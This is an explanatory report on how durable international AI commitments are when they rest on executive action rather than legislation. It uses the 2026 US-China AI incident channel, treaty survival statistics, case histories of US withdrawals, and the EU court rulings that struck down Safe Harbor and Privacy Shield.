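# How durable are international AI commitments built on executive action rather than statute

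## The legal forms an AI commitment can take and who can undo each

An international AI commitment is a promise that a government or company makes to people outside its own country about how it will build, test, share or restrain artificial intelligence. Governments have made these promises in joint statements, deals between their agencies and orders to their own officials, and AI companies have made them as public pledges. Most rest on executive action, meaning anything a president, government or agency does without a new vote of the legislature. Executive action is quick, which suits a technology that changes every few months, but anyone with the power to make a promise alone can usually withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

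The United States and China made a promise of this kind during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House published a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed both plans in a four-sentence notice, *Urgent* (2026). Neither country's legislature voted on the channel. What would either government have to do to abandon it, and would that be different if Congress had approved it?

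The durability of the US-China AI safety channel depends first on its legal form. Judging by the public evidence, it is a nonbinding agreement, a deal between governments that creates no obligation under international law. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, though it was written as the summit closed, a few hours before the fact sheet appeared. The two governments then issued separate statements, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese one as a single page with few details. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept calling it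 artificial intelligence.

### What "treaty" means abroad and in Washington

In international law, a treaty is any binding written agreement between states. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide written for Congress, explains that US practice reserves "treaty" for an agreement the Senate has approved and calls every other binding agreement an executive agreement. The Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement on climate change as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote, though from the other parties' point of view the United States had joined a treaty.

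Those parties have little reason to look further, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state cannot use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States never ratified the convention, but its courts and executive branch generally accept much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow out of a sense of obligation. A foreign ministry may therefore secure a binding text without asking which domestic route the president took. The route matters when a president wants to leave the agreement, because it helps determine whether anyone else in Washington has to agree.

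A binding agreement is also less secure than "binding" suggests. The US Supreme Court observed in 1884 that enforcement of a treaty depends on "the interest and the honor of the governments" that are party to it.

### Agreements between governments

An Article II treaty is named for the article of the US Constitution that provides for it. The executive branch negotiates and signs the treaty, and the president can ratify it only if two thirds of the senators present approve. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept in order to ratify.

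Once in force, the treaty binds the United States under international law, but its effect in US courts depends on the provision. Courts apply a "self-executing" provision directly, as they would a federal statute. They will enforce any other provision only after Congress passes an implementing law, and lower courts have held that provisions that spend money or create crimes need one. An AI treaty that promised funds for a testing institute, or prison terms for unlicensed training of models, would therefore need a statute as well. If Congress never passed one, domestic law would stay the same and the United States would be in breach of the treaty.

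The Constitution does not say how to end a treaty, and presidents now mostly do it alone. *The Cost of US Withdrawal From 66 International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Zelinsky, 2026) describes a single presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 that announced all 66 withdrawals. One was from the UN climate convention, as *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) notes. The Senate had approved that treaty in 1992. Congress has barred the president from unilaterally withdrawing from NATO's founding treaty. *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (Sokol, 2026) finds that this appears to be the first such prohibition and that no precedent directly settles whether it would survive a legal challenge.

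A congressional-executive agreement is equally binding abroad but needs only ordinary legislation, passed by simple majorities in both houses. Congress can give permission in advance, approve a finished text, or combine the two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023). The CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, gives advance permission for data-sharing agreements, but only on detailed terms and only with countries whose laws robustly protect privacy and civil liberties. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI testing, but the method is not limited to data agreements.

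The authorising statute can also fix how such an agreement ends. Where it doesn't, presidents claim the right to withdraw without Congress. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions bind the executive branch, took that view of the North American trade agreement NAFTA in 2018. Critics answered that only Congress may regulate foreign commerce, so only Congress could approve a withdrawal. A new trade agreement replaced NAFTA before any court ruled on the question. Presidents now often make trade deals without Congress's advance approval, even though Congress has broad powers over trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* lists the 2025 deals with the United Kingdom and the European Union among them.

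A sole executive agreement, such as the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, rests on the president's constitutional authority alone. It binds the United States internationally and can override the law of a US state, but courts have held that it yields to a federal statute on matters the Constitution gives to Congress. According to Mulligan, it is generally accepted that a president who can make such an agreement alone can also end it alone.

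Some AI agreements would probably fall between these last two categories. Several scholars argue that a president can make a binding agreement without a specific authorising law if existing powers are enough to carry it out, domestic law stays the same and Congress has not expressly objected. The Obama administration defended an anti-counterfeiting agreement partly on this ground. Opponents reply that the separation of powers requires authority for the promise itself, and that the power to do something domestically does not include the power to promise it to other countries. A binding pact to share the results of model tests that an agency already runs would raise this dispute.

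Nonbinding agreements avoid it, which is part of their appeal. The best-known is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made Cold War promises on borders and human rights. A nonbinding agreement can carry political weight, but it changes no law, and a president can withdraw from it without asking Congress or giving notice. It can be hard to tell whether an agreement is binding. Under State Department rules, an agreement is presumed binding unless the text or other clear evidence, such as the negotiating history, indicates otherwise. If Washington and Beijing had signed an unpublished text on the incident channel, its wording could change the classification.

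The executive branch usually chooses the form itself. The State Department weighs eight factors, including the risk to the nation as a whole, the need for new legislation, past practice, Congress's preference and the need for speed. Arms control is an exception with some bearing on AI. A 1961 law generally bars the executive from obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or further legislation. That law would not cover a hotline, but it could well cover a cap on military AI systems.

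Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 out of concern that the executive was making binding international agreements without its knowledge, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress. The law originally required the executive to report only binding agreements, but Congress amended it in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Since September 2023, the State Department has also had to report nonbinding agreements likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, except those made under military or intelligence powers. This reporting requirement does not give Congress a veto over the agreements.

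### Acts inside one country

A government can also keep an international promise, or make one in effect, through its own domestic acts. The strongest of these is a statute. Congress enacts it with the president's signature or by a two-thirds vote of each house to override a veto, and only another statute can repeal it. But a statute is not a promise to anyone abroad, and it can conflict with one. When a federal statute and a self-executing treaty conflict, US courts apply whichever came later. Congress can therefore supersede an earlier treaty in US law, leaving the United States in breach of an international obligation it still owes.

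An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It must stay within the powers that the Constitution or a statute gives the president, and any later president can revoke it with a signature.

Agencies also make agreements directly with companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models, the most capable AI systems, under such arrangements. These agreements are not treaties under international law because companies are not states. How long they last depends on their terms and on both sides' willingness to continue.

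A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Companies have often made these promises at the request of governments, sometimes at international summits. Breaking a promise made this way brings more publicity and embarrassment, but the company can still rewrite it.

| Form | Who makes it | Binding under international law? | Effect on US law | Who can end it, and how fast |
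|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | President, with two thirds of senators present | Yes | Equal to a statute if self-executing; otherwise needs one | In practice the president, after the treaty's notice period, often six months or a year |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President, with ordinary legislation | Yes | Same as a treaty | Whoever the authorising statute names; if it is silent, presidents claim the power. Notice periods apply |
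| Sole executive agreement | President | Yes | Overrides state law; usually yields to federal statutes on Congress's subjects | President, after any notice period |
| Nonbinding agreement | President or agency | No | None | President, at once |
| Statute | Congress and president, or Congress over a veto | No | Full force of law | Congress, by a new statute; commonly months or years |
| Executive order | President | No | Directs agencies within existing law | Any president, at once |
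| Agency agreement with a company | Agency and company | No | None beyond its own terms | Usually either side, on the agreed notice |
| Voluntary commitment | Company | No | None by itself | The company, at once |

In the United Kingdom's parliamentary system, the government negotiates, signs and ratifies treaties. Under a 2010 act, it must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. This requirement does not apply to nonbinding memoranda. A treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates, and ministers can usually withdraw from one on their own authority unless withdrawal would change domestic law. A British government normally has a majority in the Commons, so it can usually repeal an AI law it no longer wants. A statute therefore protects a commitment less in Britain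 than in the United States, where a hostile Congress can block a president from repealing one.

### Three tests of durability

Three kinds of event can end a commitment, and the forms in the table do not stand up to them equally well.

A court can undo a commitment by annulling it or refusing to apply it. A nonbinding agreement contains little for a judge to annul, so acts with legal consequences are more exposed. EU judges have twice struck down an adequacy decision, the European Commission's finding that another country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely.

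An election is the second test, because it can give the power to withdraw to people who never made the promise. If a commitment has a long notice period, a new government may be able to cancel a withdrawal before it takes effect. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization lets it leave on one year's notice. President Trump gave notice in 2020, and President Biden rescinded it in January 2021, before the year was up. Trump started the process again in January 2025, so the notice period did not protect the commitment from the next change of president.

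The third test is policy reversal, when officials change their minds while still in office and the other side has no election to alert it to a possible change. An executive order fares badly on this test because the president who issued it can revoke it alone, whereas repealing a statute requires Congress. Officials may also signal the limits of their support from the start. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, as insisting that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

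All three tests concern whether a commitment formally survives. Durability also requires that somebody keeps acting on it, and a commitment can remain formally in place after that stops. In 2021 the United States endorsed a plan for taxing the digital economy drawn up at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It never entered a binding agreement on the plan or legislated any part of it, according to *President Trump Begins Second Term by Withdrawing the United States from International Agreements and Institutions* (2025). President Trump withdrew the endorsement by memorandum on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The commitment had formally lasted more than three years, though Congress had done nothing to carry it out in that time.

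The incident channel could also lapse without either president revoking anything. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Governments can also apply a treaty's terms for decades without ratifying it. In 1978 the executive branch sent the Senate a treaty fixing the maritime boundary with Cuba. The treaty was still unratified when Mulligan wrote in 2023, but the two governments had applied its terms for 45 years through a series of two-year executive agreements.

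## How long treaties, executive agreements and nonbinding deals have lasted

The boundary arrangement with Cuba is a single, unusual case. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019) provides broader evidence on whether legal form affects durability. It examined almost 8,000 binding US agreements and found that Article II treaties stayed in force much longer than executive agreements. Critics mostly dispute what this difference means. The study does not cover nonbinding deals.

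### What the count of agreements found

Each year the State Department publishes *Treaties in Force*, a list of the binding agreements it considers current. A companion guide lists the entries removed since the previous edition. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when its entry was removed, and he identified Article II treaties by the document number each receives when it is sent to the Senate.

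His data cover 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. About 5% of them, or roughly 400, were treaties. That share varied by subject, from 94% of extradition agreements to 17% of human rights agreements and 1% of defence agreements. By the end of the period, 20% of all the agreements had gone out of force, after an average of 7.3 years.

The other 80% were still in force, so nobody knew how long they would last. Averaging only the agreements that had ended would make every form look short-lived. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial closes with some patients still alive, deals with this by counting an agreement still in force in 2012 as having lasted at least until then.

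Nyarko's main tool was the Cox model, a standard form of survival analysis. It works with the hazard, roughly the chance that an agreement which has lasted until now will end in the coming year. Each agreement's hazard is a baseline that can rise or fall with age, multiplied by a factor for its characteristics:

hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic, such as whether the agreement is a treaty (1) or not (0), and each b is a coefficient estimated from the data. If the coefficient on treaty form is negative, treaties end less often than executive agreements that match them on age and everything else in the model. The researcher doesn't have to guess the shape of the baseline, but must assume that the ratio between two agreements' hazards is the same at every age. Nyarko tested this assumption and found that it failed for 31 of 264 variables,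 but not for treaty form.

Treaties and executive agreements also differ in ways that have little to do with legal form, so he ran five versions of the model. The simplest compared only the two forms. The fuller ones controlled for the president who signed, the subject and the partner country, and then for either the president's share of Senate seats and divided government or a score for the president's strength in the Senate. That score is the number of seats held by the president's party times how consistently its members vote together, minus the same product for the opposition. Treaties lasted significantly longer in all five versions and when he switched to a different statistical model.

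The size of the gap takes a short calculation. Nyarko estimated the treaty coefficient separately for agreements signed when the president was weak in the Senate (−1.315) and when the president was strong there (−1.171). Taking the exponential of a coefficient turns it into a hazard ratio:

- exp(−1.315) ≈ 0.27
- exp(−1.171) ≈ 0.31

In any given year, a treaty was about 27% to 31% as likely to end as a comparable executive agreement. If 3 in 100 executive agreements of a given age ended in a year, fewer than 1 in 100 comparable treaties would.

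About one typical treaty in seven ended within 30 years, compared with two in five typical executive agreements, based on the probabilities of 0.14 and 0.4 from the working paper's survival curves. The paper's best-known figures are higher. It reports a 0.15 probability that a typical treaty from 1982 had broken down by 2012, and a 0.5 probability for a typical executive agreement. These are almost certainly cumulative hazards, meaning sums of the yearly hazards, which are always somewhat larger than the matching probabilities. Converting each cumulative hazard H to a probability with 1 − exp(−H) gives 0.14 for the treaty and 0.39 for the executive agreement, which closely match the survival curves. The ratio of the two hazards, 0.15 divided by 0.5, is 0.30, which is within the range above.

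The "typical" agreement here is a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan, because Nyarko set each category to its most common value. Only 1% of defence agreements were treaties, so the treaty side of the comparison describes a kind of agreement the United States has rarely made.

### Agreements that Congress approved

*Treaties in Force* does not separate congressional-executive agreements from sole executive agreements, which a president makes alone. The distinction matters because many scholars consider a congressional-executive agreement a full substitute for a treaty, but hardly anyone thinks the same of a sole executive agreement. Earlier counts put sole executive agreements at 5% to 6% of the total. Nyarko therefore made the assumption least favorable to his argument, that the shortest-lived agreements were all sole executive agreements, and removed them, up to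 a tenth of the data. Treaties still lasted significantly longer than the remaining agreements.

For the 2019 version, he also looked for agreements that Congress approved after negotiations ended, by searching the two years before each approving statute for agreements with the country it named. That version concludes that treaties outlast congressional-executive agreements, a narrower claim than the working paper's. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Cambridge University Press's summary for general readers, draws the same comparison and likens a treaty to a "pinky promise".

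This went against an influential argument by Oona Hathaway, a Yale Law School professor who had proposed replacing most treaties with congressional-executive agreements. In *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008), she argued that these agreements can create stronger commitments than treaties, partly because Congress can approve one and write it into domestic law in a single vote, whereas many treaties need a second vote that may never come. She also thought a president would find it harder to leave a congressional-executive agreement without Congress.

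The data are weaker evidence against Hathaway's claim than they seem. Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that she was comparing treaties with agreements that Congress approves after seeing the text, which are rare. Most congressional-executive agreements rest on permission that Congress gave in advance, sometimes decades earlier. An AI agreement that both houses debated and passed would differ greatly from the average executive agreement in the data, and could last longer.

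### Why agreements end

Swaine, a law professor at George Washington University, raises the more basic objection that *Treaties in Force* does not record why an agreement disappeared. The United States may have withdrawn, the other side may have withdrawn, both may have agreed to stop, or a newer agreement may have replaced the old one. Only an American withdrawal is evidence about American reliability. The list can also overstate durability, since a government can violate or ignore an agreement for years while it stays listed. Swaine calls some of the agreements still listed "zombie pacts". Nyarko measured only whether an agreement was formally in force, not whether anyone carried it out.

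Agreements also end because the parties meant them to. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that Nyarko's study omits the most important variable, how long the parties intended the agreement to last. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States signed four short agreements to sell surplus farm goods to Taiwan, each of which changed the list of goods or the quantities. Under Nyarko's method, agreements like these would count as a series of failures, although the two governments were cooperating throughout.

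Her other example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent deal would have been very hard to reach, but a temporary one gave every country a reason to comply until the next round of talks. Members renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and the cooperation survived even though Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that time.

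Koremenos backs the examples with a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions, such as volatile prices, and far more likely to have an end date.

End dates probably explain some of Nyarko's gap, but we can't tell how much from her figures. She showed that end dates and executive agreements go together, but she did not rerun Nyarko's model with end dates included. His controls for subject already remove part of the problem, because they compare farm agreements mainly with other farm agreements. He also anticipated the objection, arguing that parties that doubt each other may choose a short term for that reason, so an early expiry can itself be a sign of unreliability. Swaine answers that nobody knows how often this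 happens, or which party had the doubts.

For AI, intended duration may matter more than the main result. Koremenos finds that fixed terms suit conditions the parties cannot predict, and what AI models will be able to do in five years is very hard to predict. A three-year testing agreement that both governments renewed four times would look fragile in Nyarko's data, but it could easily be more useful than a permanent treaty too vague to require anyone to change anything.

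### Whether the treaty form causes the durability

Even if durability could be measured perfectly, comparing how long treaties and other agreements last would not show whether legal form affects durability, because presidents choose the form. A treaty requires months of effort and concessions to senators from the other party, and a president who expected to drop the promise soon would have little reason to seek one. If presidents reserve treaties for promises they already mean to keep, treaties will last longer even if the form itself has no effect.

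Nyarko largely accepts this reading. He builds on the political scientist Lisa Martin's argument that a president's willingness to take an agreement through the Senate shows other governments that he is committed to it. On this theory, the gap in durability should be widest when Senate votes are hardest to get. Nyarko's two hazard ratios, 0.27 and 0.31, differ in that direction but only slightly, and he calls the evidence preliminary. The president's party usually held between 45 and 55 Senate seats during those decades, so reaching two thirds was never easy and there was little variation to test.

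Presidents do not always choose the form of an agreement. Swaine notes that SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union, became a treaty because the Senate insisted on it. Russia wanted binding commitments in the 2002 arms reduction agreement, but American senators again demanded the treaty. Foreign governments seem to have rarely held out for Senate approval. Senators may demand treaties for the agreements with the largest long-term stakes, and those agreements might have lasted in any form.

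Selection limits what a government can gain by changing the form of an AI promise. When a president uses political capital to secure a treaty, foreign governments learn something about that president's intentions but much less about the next president's. An administration that put a lukewarm pledge into treaty form should not expect the risk of the pledge ending to drop by 70%, because most treaties in the data were stronger commitments to begin with.

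### The move to nonbinding deals

Presidents have been making fewer binding agreements of every kind. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about five, according to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway. President Trump sent five in the first three and a half years of his first term. Executive agreements have declined too, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama, and the State Department's published series lists only 62 for 2022.

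The United States has come to rely heavily on nonbinding deals. Bradley and colleagues found that most of the consequential international agreements of the last three administrations they studied were nonbinding, and officials and experts in other countries described a similar shift. The researchers built the first databases of these deals, one for joint statements and communiqués and one for more formal nonbinding agreements. They collected more than 3,000 agreements, many of which had never been public, by sending freedom-of-information requests to more than 20 federal agencies, suing three departments and interviewing officials.

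A nonbinding deal lets a president avoid a vote in Congress and choose from a wider range of subjects. The executive branch maintains that such a deal can cover practically any topic, whereas most commentators limit sole executive agreements to matters within the president's own constitutional powers. Until the reporting law changed in 2023, officials could also keep nonbinding deals from Congress and the public. The president may give up little by making a deal nonbinding, because international law has always depended heavily on reputation and on each side's fear that the other will stop cooperating, and both pressures apply to nonbinding promises.

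Nyarko's method is hard to apply to nonbinding deals because it needs an official list from which agreements are removed when they end, and nonbinding deals have had no central register. Many also have no clear end, since officials simply stop mentioning an old communiqué. The evidence on how long these deals last therefore comes from individual cases, and the famous ones drew attention because they collapsed.

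### Iran, Paris and the UN climate convention

The Iran nuclear deal is the best known of these. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Negotiators took about 20 months to get from an interim deal in November 2013 to the final text in July 2015. The Obama administration made the agreement nonbinding because, as Secretary of State John Kerry told a House committee, "you can't pass a treaty anymore." The Senate would not have approved this deal as a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds vote. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting it.

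In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an executive agreement with the stroke of a pen. President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, about two and a half years after it formally took effect in October 2015. Much of the US commitment consisted of waivers of sanctions laws that the president had to keep renewing, so he could break it mainly by not renewing them. Companies got 90 or 180 days to wind down their business with Iran, but Iran had no right to any notice. Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them.

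US participation in the Paris Agreement, a binding executive agreement, lasted longer, in two separate stretches. Under the agreement, no country may give notice of withdrawal until three years after it enters into force, and withdrawal then takes another year. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but he could not complete the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after he stood for re-election. President Biden signed the documents to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined 30 days later. President Trump started a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The three-year bar had expired, so the United States was able to leave a year later, in January 2026.

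The notice clause worked once, keeping the United States in the Paris Agreement for more than three years after the president renounced it, nearly until a president who wanted to stay took office. But it preserved only membership. The administration said in 2017 that it would immediately stop carrying out the American emissions target, and the clause gave nobody a way to prevent that.

The 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, should have been the safest of the three because the Senate had approved it. Presidents of both parties kept the United States in it for more than 30 years, but President Trump announced a withdrawal in January 2026. The United States had already missed the April 2025 deadline for the yearly emissions inventory that the convention requires.

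| Commitment | Legal form | In effect for the United States | US exit | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | Nonbinding agreement | October 2015 | May 2018 | 2½ years |
| Paris Agreement, first period | Executive agreement | November 2016 | November 2020 | 4 years |
| Paris Agreement, second period | Executive agreement | February 2021 | January 2026 | 5 years |
| UN climate convention | Article II treaty | March 1994 | Announced January 2026 | 32 years to the announcement |

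The order matches Nyarko's result, with the treaty lasting longest. But the convention required little of the United States beyond reporting and general efforts, as Koremenos would expect of a long-lived treaty. The Iran deal required the United States to lift sanctions that most senators wanted to keep, so if the Obama administration had insisted on a treaty, there would probably have been no agreement.

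The convention's history also shows a weakness peculiar to treaties, which is that a withdrawal can be harder to reverse than the original commitment. The president could leave the convention without a Senate vote, but returning may require the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Some lawyers argue that the Senate's 1992 approval is still valid and that a later president could rely on it to return. A president can rejoin the Paris Agreement with a signature, but only if the United States is a party to the convention.

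### Leaving a treaty without Congress

The Constitution does not specify how to end a treaty, so people disagree about whether the president can do it alone. Those who think Congress must be involved argue that treaties are part of the supreme law of the land and that presidents cannot repeal laws on their own. Defenders of presidential power compare ending a treaty to dismissing a cabinet secretary, which the president can do without the Senate even though the Senate must confirm the appointment. They add that the president represents the country abroad and may need to react quickly when another party violates a treaty. In the nineteenth century, presidents usually ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate. In the twentieth, they increasingly acted alone, and each unopposed withdrawal became a precedent for later ones.

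*Goldwater v. Carter* gave the Supreme Court its best chance to decide whether a president can end a treaty alone. In December 1978, as part of recognising the government in Beijing, President Carter announced that he would end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, giving the one year's notice it required. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge agreed that Carter needed the approval of either two thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses. The appeals court reversed that ruling, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument.

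The justices could not agree on a reason. Four considered the dispute a political question for the elected branches to settle. Justice Powell thought a court might decide such a case, but only after Congress as a body had taken a position against the president, which it had not done. Only Justice Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the merits, based on the president's power to recognise foreign governments. *Goldwater* therefore never held that presidents may withdraw from treaties on their own, but its practical effect has been almost the same, because later challengers could expect that they would probably lose before a judge reached the merits.

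Congress used an opening left by Powell's opinion to pass a law in December 2023 that forbids the president to suspend, terminate or withdraw from NATO's founding treaty unless two thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act allowing it. The law also denies funds for an unauthorised withdrawal. Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, two of the scholars behind the nonbinding-agreements databases, had considered an earlier bill of this kind in 2019. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) records that they accepted that a president can leave a treaty when Congress is silent, but thought his authority "would be much less certain" if Congress barred the exit. They also expected that such a law could make courts substantially more likely to rule on the merits.

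Their reasoning follows Justice Jackson's framework from a 1952 Supreme Court case on President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. A president acting against a prohibition can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president exclusively. Past withdrawals made when Congress was silent are weak evidence of such exclusive power.

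The executive branch claims exclusive power to withdraw from treaties, and it has acted on that claim. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In December 2019, Congress passed a law requiring the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving the other members notice of withdrawal. The administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the United States left that November. In a September 2020 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 120-day rule unconstitutionally interfered with the president's exclusive authority to carry out treaties, including by withdrawing from them. No court reviewed the opinion. Under its reasoning, an outright ban on withdrawal, like the one in the NATO law, would also be unconstitutional.

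The same administration did observe the six-month notice period in the Open Skies Treaty itself. Until a court rules otherwise, a government that wants time to react before the United States leaves an AI agreement would do better to negotiate a notice period into the agreement than to rely on Congress to impose one.

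## Why European courts struck down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

American courts have mostly stayed out of disputes about presidents leaving international agreements, but the EU's highest court has annulled two arrangements that let companies send personal data from Europe to the United States. Both rulings followed complaints by Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user. Safe Harbor lasted from July 2000 to October 2015, and its successor, Privacy Shield, from July 2016 to July 2020. Neither the US government nor the European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked to end either one.

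### Two executive acts joined together

Under a 1995 directive, companies could generally send personal data outside the EU only if the destination ensured "an adequate level of protection". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, works in much the same way. The European Commission can decide that a country meets this standard (an "adequacy decision") based on its domestic law or its international commitments. While the decision stands, data can move freely to that country, and national regulators cannot block a transfer on the ground that the Commission was wrong.

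The United States was a hard case because it had no general privacy law for business, only a mix of sector-specific statutes and self-regulation. The EU and the United States therefore agreed to approve individual companies instead of the whole country. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 July 2000 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (2000) allowed an American company to join Safe Harbor by publicly committing to a set of privacy principles and certifying to the US Commerce Department that it followed them. Joining was voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against a member that broke its commitments. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had certified, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple.

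Neither Congress nor the European Parliament voted to make this deal binding, although both halves of it rested on legislation. The US Commerce Department issued the Safe Harbor principles on 21 July 2000, along with a memorandum on damages, an overview of enforcement, and letters from the FTC and the Transportation Department. Five days later, the European Commission adopted a decision accepting the package as adequate. It did so despite a resolution on the draft in which the European Parliament (2000) had warned that courts might treat the exchange of letters as an international agreement made without Parliament's required assent. Parliament had also wanted individuals to have a right of appeal to an independent public body.

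Companies could depart from the principles as far as national security, the public interest or law enforcement required. Both of Schrems's cases depended on this exception.

### Schrems I and the "essentially equivalent" test

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Schrems complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner on 25 June, because European users contract with Facebook's Irish subsidiary, which moved their data to servers in the United States. He argued that American law and practice did not protect the data from government surveillance. The regulator rejected the complaint because it saw no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's data and because the European Commission had already found American protection adequate.

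Schrems took the regulator to the Irish High Court. The court accepted that the surveillance served necessary aims but found that Snowden had exposed "significant over-reach" by the NSA and other agencies. In July 2014 it asked the EU's top court whether the Commission's finding prevented a national regulator from investigating the matter.

In *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), usually called Schrems I, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national regulators cannot overrule an adequacy decision but must still examine complaints about data protection in the country it covers. A user whose complaint is rejected can sue in a national court, and a regulator that finds a complaint convincing must be able to sue as well. If the national judge also doubts that the decision is valid, the case goes to the Court of Justice, which alone can annul an EU act.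 Schrems had never formally contested the validity of Safe Harbor, but the Court examined it because his complaint made sense only if the Commission had been wrong to approve it.

The directive did not define "adequate". The Court read the word as requiring protection "essentially equivalent" to what people have inside the EU under the directive and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. A country outside the EU may use different methods, provided they work in practice.

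The ruling also made every adequacy decision less secure. The Commission must periodically check whether its finding is still justified, and judges must consider events since the decision was adopted. A decision that was sound when adopted can therefore become invalid if the other country's law changes or someone leaks how its agencies behave. The Court added that its review should be strict because so many people's rights were at stake.

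Safe Harbor fell well short of this standard. Its principles applied only to companies, so they did not restrain the NSA. Companies also had to disregard the principles, without limit, when they conflicted with national security requirements. The Commission's decision did not find that American rules restricted the US government's access to Europeans' data, or that Europeans had an effective legal remedy against it. The FTC could act against companies that broke their promises, but not against state surveillance.

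The Commission's own reviews were damaging too. In November 2013 it had reported that US agencies could use the transferred data beyond what national security strictly required, and that nobody, European or American, could go to court to see, correct or erase what the surveillance programmes had collected. The Court of Justice treated these as the most serious kind of defect, because the Charter allows governments to limit rights for good reasons but not to take away their essence. Under the Court's case law, generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life, and a law that offers no legal remedy fails to respect the essence of the right to judicial protection.

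The Court annulled the whole decision on 6 October 2015, but on a narrower formal ground than this reasoning. The Commission had never stated that the United States in fact "ensures" adequate protection through its law or international commitments. That omission was enough for the Court to annul the decision without examining the content of the Safe Harbor principles. The Court also found that the Commission had exceeded its powers by restricting when national regulators could act. Schrems I did not formally hold that American surveillance law was inadequate, which left room to hope that a better-documented decision would survive.

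### Privacy Shield added more letters

In 2013, two years before Schrems I, the Commission concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue as it stood, but that revoking it would hurt companies on both sides of the Atlantic. It made 13 recommendations and opened talks with the United States in 2014. The negotiators sped up after Schrems I, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 12.7.2016 pursuant to Directive 95/46/EC* (2016) established Privacy Shield nine months after the ruling.

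Privacy Shield kept self-certification but set stricter requirements for companies, which had to renew their certification every year and give Europeans free, independent dispute resolution, according to the International Trade Administration's *Privacy Shield Framework* (2016). The Commerce Department also doubled the staff supervising the programme. These changes addressed complaints about companies, but the Court's main concern had been the US government.

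The Commission relied on assurances from US officials about government access to data. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote two letters about the limits on surveillance, and the Justice Department wrote another about law enforcement. Secretary of State John Kerry promised an ombudsperson to handle Europeans' complaints about intelligence agencies. The Commission's decision defined Privacy Shield as the privacy principles and these "official representations and commitments".

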